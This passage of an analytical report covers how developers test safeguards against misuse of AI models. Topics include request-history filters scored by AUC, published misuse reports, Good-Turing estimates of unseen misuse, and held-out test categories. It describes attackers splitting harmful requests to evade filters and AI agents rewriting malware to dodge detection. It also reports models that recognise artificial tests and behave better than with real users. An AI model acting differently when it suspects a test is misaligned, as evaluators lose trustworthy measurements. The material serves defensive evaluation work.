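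Filters that check one request at a time did poorly. Brown and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a filter rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A standard guard model scored 0.71 on requests that used other attacks and 0.60 on the split ones. Training it on examples of both kinds raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

They therefore propose judging a user's requests together. The system scores every request, keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones and uses a model to judge whether, taken together, they suggest misuse. On simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, the method raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained guard. False alarms became much more common when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

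Even an AUC of 0.86 would leave a developer with many false alarms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning harm, and the system flags 80% of those users and 10% of the rest, which is roughly what such an AUC allows. Among a million users, it would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 innocent ones. The developer could reasonably use the flags to decide whose requests to review, but not to ban people automatically.

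To test this kind of safeguard, a developer needs a test set made up of users' question histories. For the health chatbot, one item might pair everything that a user who invented symptoms asked over several weeks with the questions of an honest patient with the same complaint. Writing such histories takes much longer than writing single requests, which probably helps explain why test sets have so few of them.

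### What developers find

Developers see real usage histories, and some publish what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) follows earlier reports from March, August and November 2025. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. A list of harmful prompts could easily miss distillation, because every question involved can be ordinary.

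Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every action fitted somewhere. But the catalogue had no entry for using AI agents to carry out many steps in sequence with little human direction, which set the most dangerous operations apart. Several low-risk accounts used more techniques than the operator with the highest risk score, who used 30. A developer could therefore test for every technique in the catalogue and still not test for this use of agents.

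Ideally, researchers would sort logged harmful requests and benchmark prompts by the same topics, then compare their wording, length, language and use of tools. But public evidence covers only parts of this comparison.

Real misuse differs most clearly from the test sets in its use of tools. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which writes and runs software for the user, whereas most test sets consist of chat messages. For *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 groups of Korean requests, each with a harmful and a harmless version in six forms that varied features such as politeness and authority. Three Qwen3 models gave no detectably unsafe replies without tools but broke safety rules with them, most often when the request sounded urgent. Testing the same requests only as chat messages would have missed these failures.

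There is more advice than measurement on the wording and language of test prompts. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide for companies that build on language models, warns that public test prompts may not resemble what real attackers type. It recommends prompts that reflect real users and local language, culture and regulation.

Models also sometimes recognise artificial prompts as tests and behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's models suspected a test far more often in traditional tests than in real conversations replayed from past traffic, where the rate was close to that in actual use. A benchmark could therefore match the topics and length of real misuse and still get better behaviour than a real user would.

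### Misuse that nobody noticed

Real cases aren't a fair sample either, because a developer can record only the misuse it notices. Anthropic's September report, for example, covers only operations that the company disrupted, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded. The report is good evidence that people try to misuse these models, as David Stiefel says in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He also finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted these attempts, but the report provides almost no evidence about the share that Anthropic catches.

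The same problem affects comparisons between models and over time. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 had been out for only about three months by the end of August, and skilled users may have gone unnoticed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study. They believe attackers changed their behaviour, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

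Cases are selected again after they are detected. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. The 832 accounts are those with enough detail to classify, which probably favours long, busy operations over someone who asked only two questions.

Public incidents have a different bias. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 harmful conversations for which all or much of the text was public. They attribute 76% of incidents to flaws in the model and only 15% to intentional abuse. These figures are useful to a company worried about embarrassment, which was the main harm in almost 90% of cases. They are weak evidence of how common misuse is, because a customer who receives an absurd answer may post a screenshot, but someone who gets a workable tax-fraud plan has every reason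 to keep quiet.

Random sampling of traffic avoids some of this, but only within the traffic the developer can see. The ChatGPT sample Williams and colleagues used left out temporary chats, business accounts, file attachments, the API, the coding tool Codex and users who hadn't agreed to share their data. There were good privacy and technical reasons for these exclusions, but people planning harm may be more likely than others to refuse to share data, and, judging by Anthropic's figures, a lot of cyber misuse happens in coding tools.

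### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer with a log of misuse can estimate how much its list of kinds leaves out. The method is the Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the log has N cases, and n₁ of them belong to kinds that appear exactly once. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is then about

n₁ / N.

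If 25 of 500 recorded cases are each the only one of their kind in the log, about 5% of the next cases will be of kinds the log doesn't contain.

To see why, suppose each of the 500 cases in the log had in turn been the newest. For 475 of them, the log would already have contained another case of the same kind. The other 25 are the only cases of their kind, so the newest case would have been of a kind not yet in the log 25 times out of 500.

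The algebra is short. Let p_i be the probability that a case is of kind i. After N independent cases, the expected chance that the next one is new is the sum over all kinds of

p_i × (1 − p_i)^N,

the probability that kind i comes next and hasn't appeared before. The expected value of n₁/N is the same sum with N − 1 in place of N. The two differ only by a factor of (1 − p_i) in each term, which is very close to 1 for rare kinds.

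The estimate has a margin of error of at least two percentage points here because it rests on only 25 cases. It also doesn't measure how many kinds are missing. The 5% could come from a few fairly common kinds or from thousands of very rare ones, and one of them could be worse than everything in the log.

The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Few cases will be unique if the health service treats all tax fraud as one kind, but many will be if it counts every scheme separately. Guru and colleagues could fit all their observations into an existing catalogue, so by its categories they had found nothing new, even though they thought it lacked the most important feature. Before counting, the developer should define kinds narrowly enough that a safeguard against one example would probably work against others of the same kind.

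The rule also assumes that the recorded cases are a random sample. Suppose patients with invented symptoms account for 20% of all misuse of the health chatbot, and its filter never flags them. The filter catches other kinds equally well, and the resulting log gives the familiar 5%. This is a fair estimate for the next case that the filter notices. But among all misuse, the share of new cases that are missing from the log is

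0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%.

A larger log wouldn't help, because the missing kind of case can't enter it. Other forms of selection also distort the estimate. In a collection chosen for novelty, like Anthropic's case studies, nearly every case could be the only one of its kind, and the rule would predict that almost all future cases will be of new kinds. If one group runs 100 accounts and the developer counts each as a separate case, the added repetition makes the estimate too low.

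The rule also assumes that the probabilities stay the same, which may not hold when adversaries adapt. Once a developer blocks the common kinds of misuse, the people behind them have a reason to try something else. Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, whose AI agents automatically changed its malware whenever security software recognised it. If people respond that quickly to being caught, next month's cases will differ from last month's, and the 5% would be out of date.

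The rule works best when people review a random sample of all conversations, including those that the filter passed. This is expensive because, if one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, reviewers must read about five million to find 500 cases. A smaller sample can still test the filter. If reviewers find 40 cases of misuse and the filter had flagged only 10 of them, the filter catches roughly a quarter of misuse, and the other 30 cases may include kinds that nobody had listed.

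### Updating the set, and what it costs

The obvious response to a newly discovered case is to add it to the test set. Anthropic reports using what it learned from each disrupted operation to strengthen its safeguards, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* expects evaluations done before release to support later refinement. One new case usually calls for several test items, including variations of the plan and harmless counterparts. Le Jeune and colleagues did something similar by pairing each harmful conversation with a version in which the system replies safely.

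Adding cases to a test set makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model fails on 2% of 400 old items and 30% of 100 new ones, its overall failure rate rises from 2% to 7.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this by keeping a fixed core set and reporting results on the additions separately. They also have to keep training cases out of the test set.

Developers can test how safeguards handle unfamiliar misuse before an incident occurs by leaving a whole category out while building the safeguards and using it only for testing. The health service might tune its filter on tax fraud and benefit fraud, then test it on forged sick notes. If the filter catches 95% of the familiar frauds and 60% of the sick notes, the 60% is a better guide to how it would handle a fraud that nobody had listed. Even that figure is probably too optimistic for the patient with invented symptoms,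 whose questions look medical. The service would also want to add sick notes to the filter's training before release, so the 60% would not be a measurement of the released version.

Outside experts, such as the family doctor who would notice the missing opioid case, can suggest held-out categories, especially if they read summaries of recent incidents. Their review takes time and has to be repeated as the system gains new users and tools. Experts in the same profession share blind spots, so a pharmacist or a fraud investigator may add more than a second doctor.

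Privacy limits how much any of these people can see. A health chatbot's logs contain questions about patients' illnesses, and a patient who mentions a rare condition and a small town may be identifiable even after names are removed. Judging requests together makes privacy harder to protect, because the service has to keep each patient's history and link it to a stable account. If it deletes conversations after a week, it may lose the early steps of a plan that takes a month, but keeping them for a year means holding a large store of sensitive records to catch a few people. Public collections of chats are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on one such collection, WildChat, were weaker than those based on OpenAI's own traffic but still informative.

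Publishing the resulting examples is risky, since a realistic harmful request with a correct answer gives readers harmful help. Brown and colleagues give researchers only controlled access to their questions, and GAO removed specific results from its public report. As with other private sets, withholding the items makes it hard for outsiders to check them for mistakes unless the developer lets vetted reviewers see them.

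*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does not use an answer key for dangerous questions. It measures how often a model agrees to answer them and, separately, how accurate the model is on a safer test of related knowledge. This makes the test much easier to share, but the two figures don't determine how often the model gives correct dangerous answers. If a model agrees to answer 50% of the dangerous questions and knows the answers to 80% of the full set, it could answer anywhere from 30% to 50% of the set correctly, depending on how many of the questions it refuses are ones it could have answered correctly.
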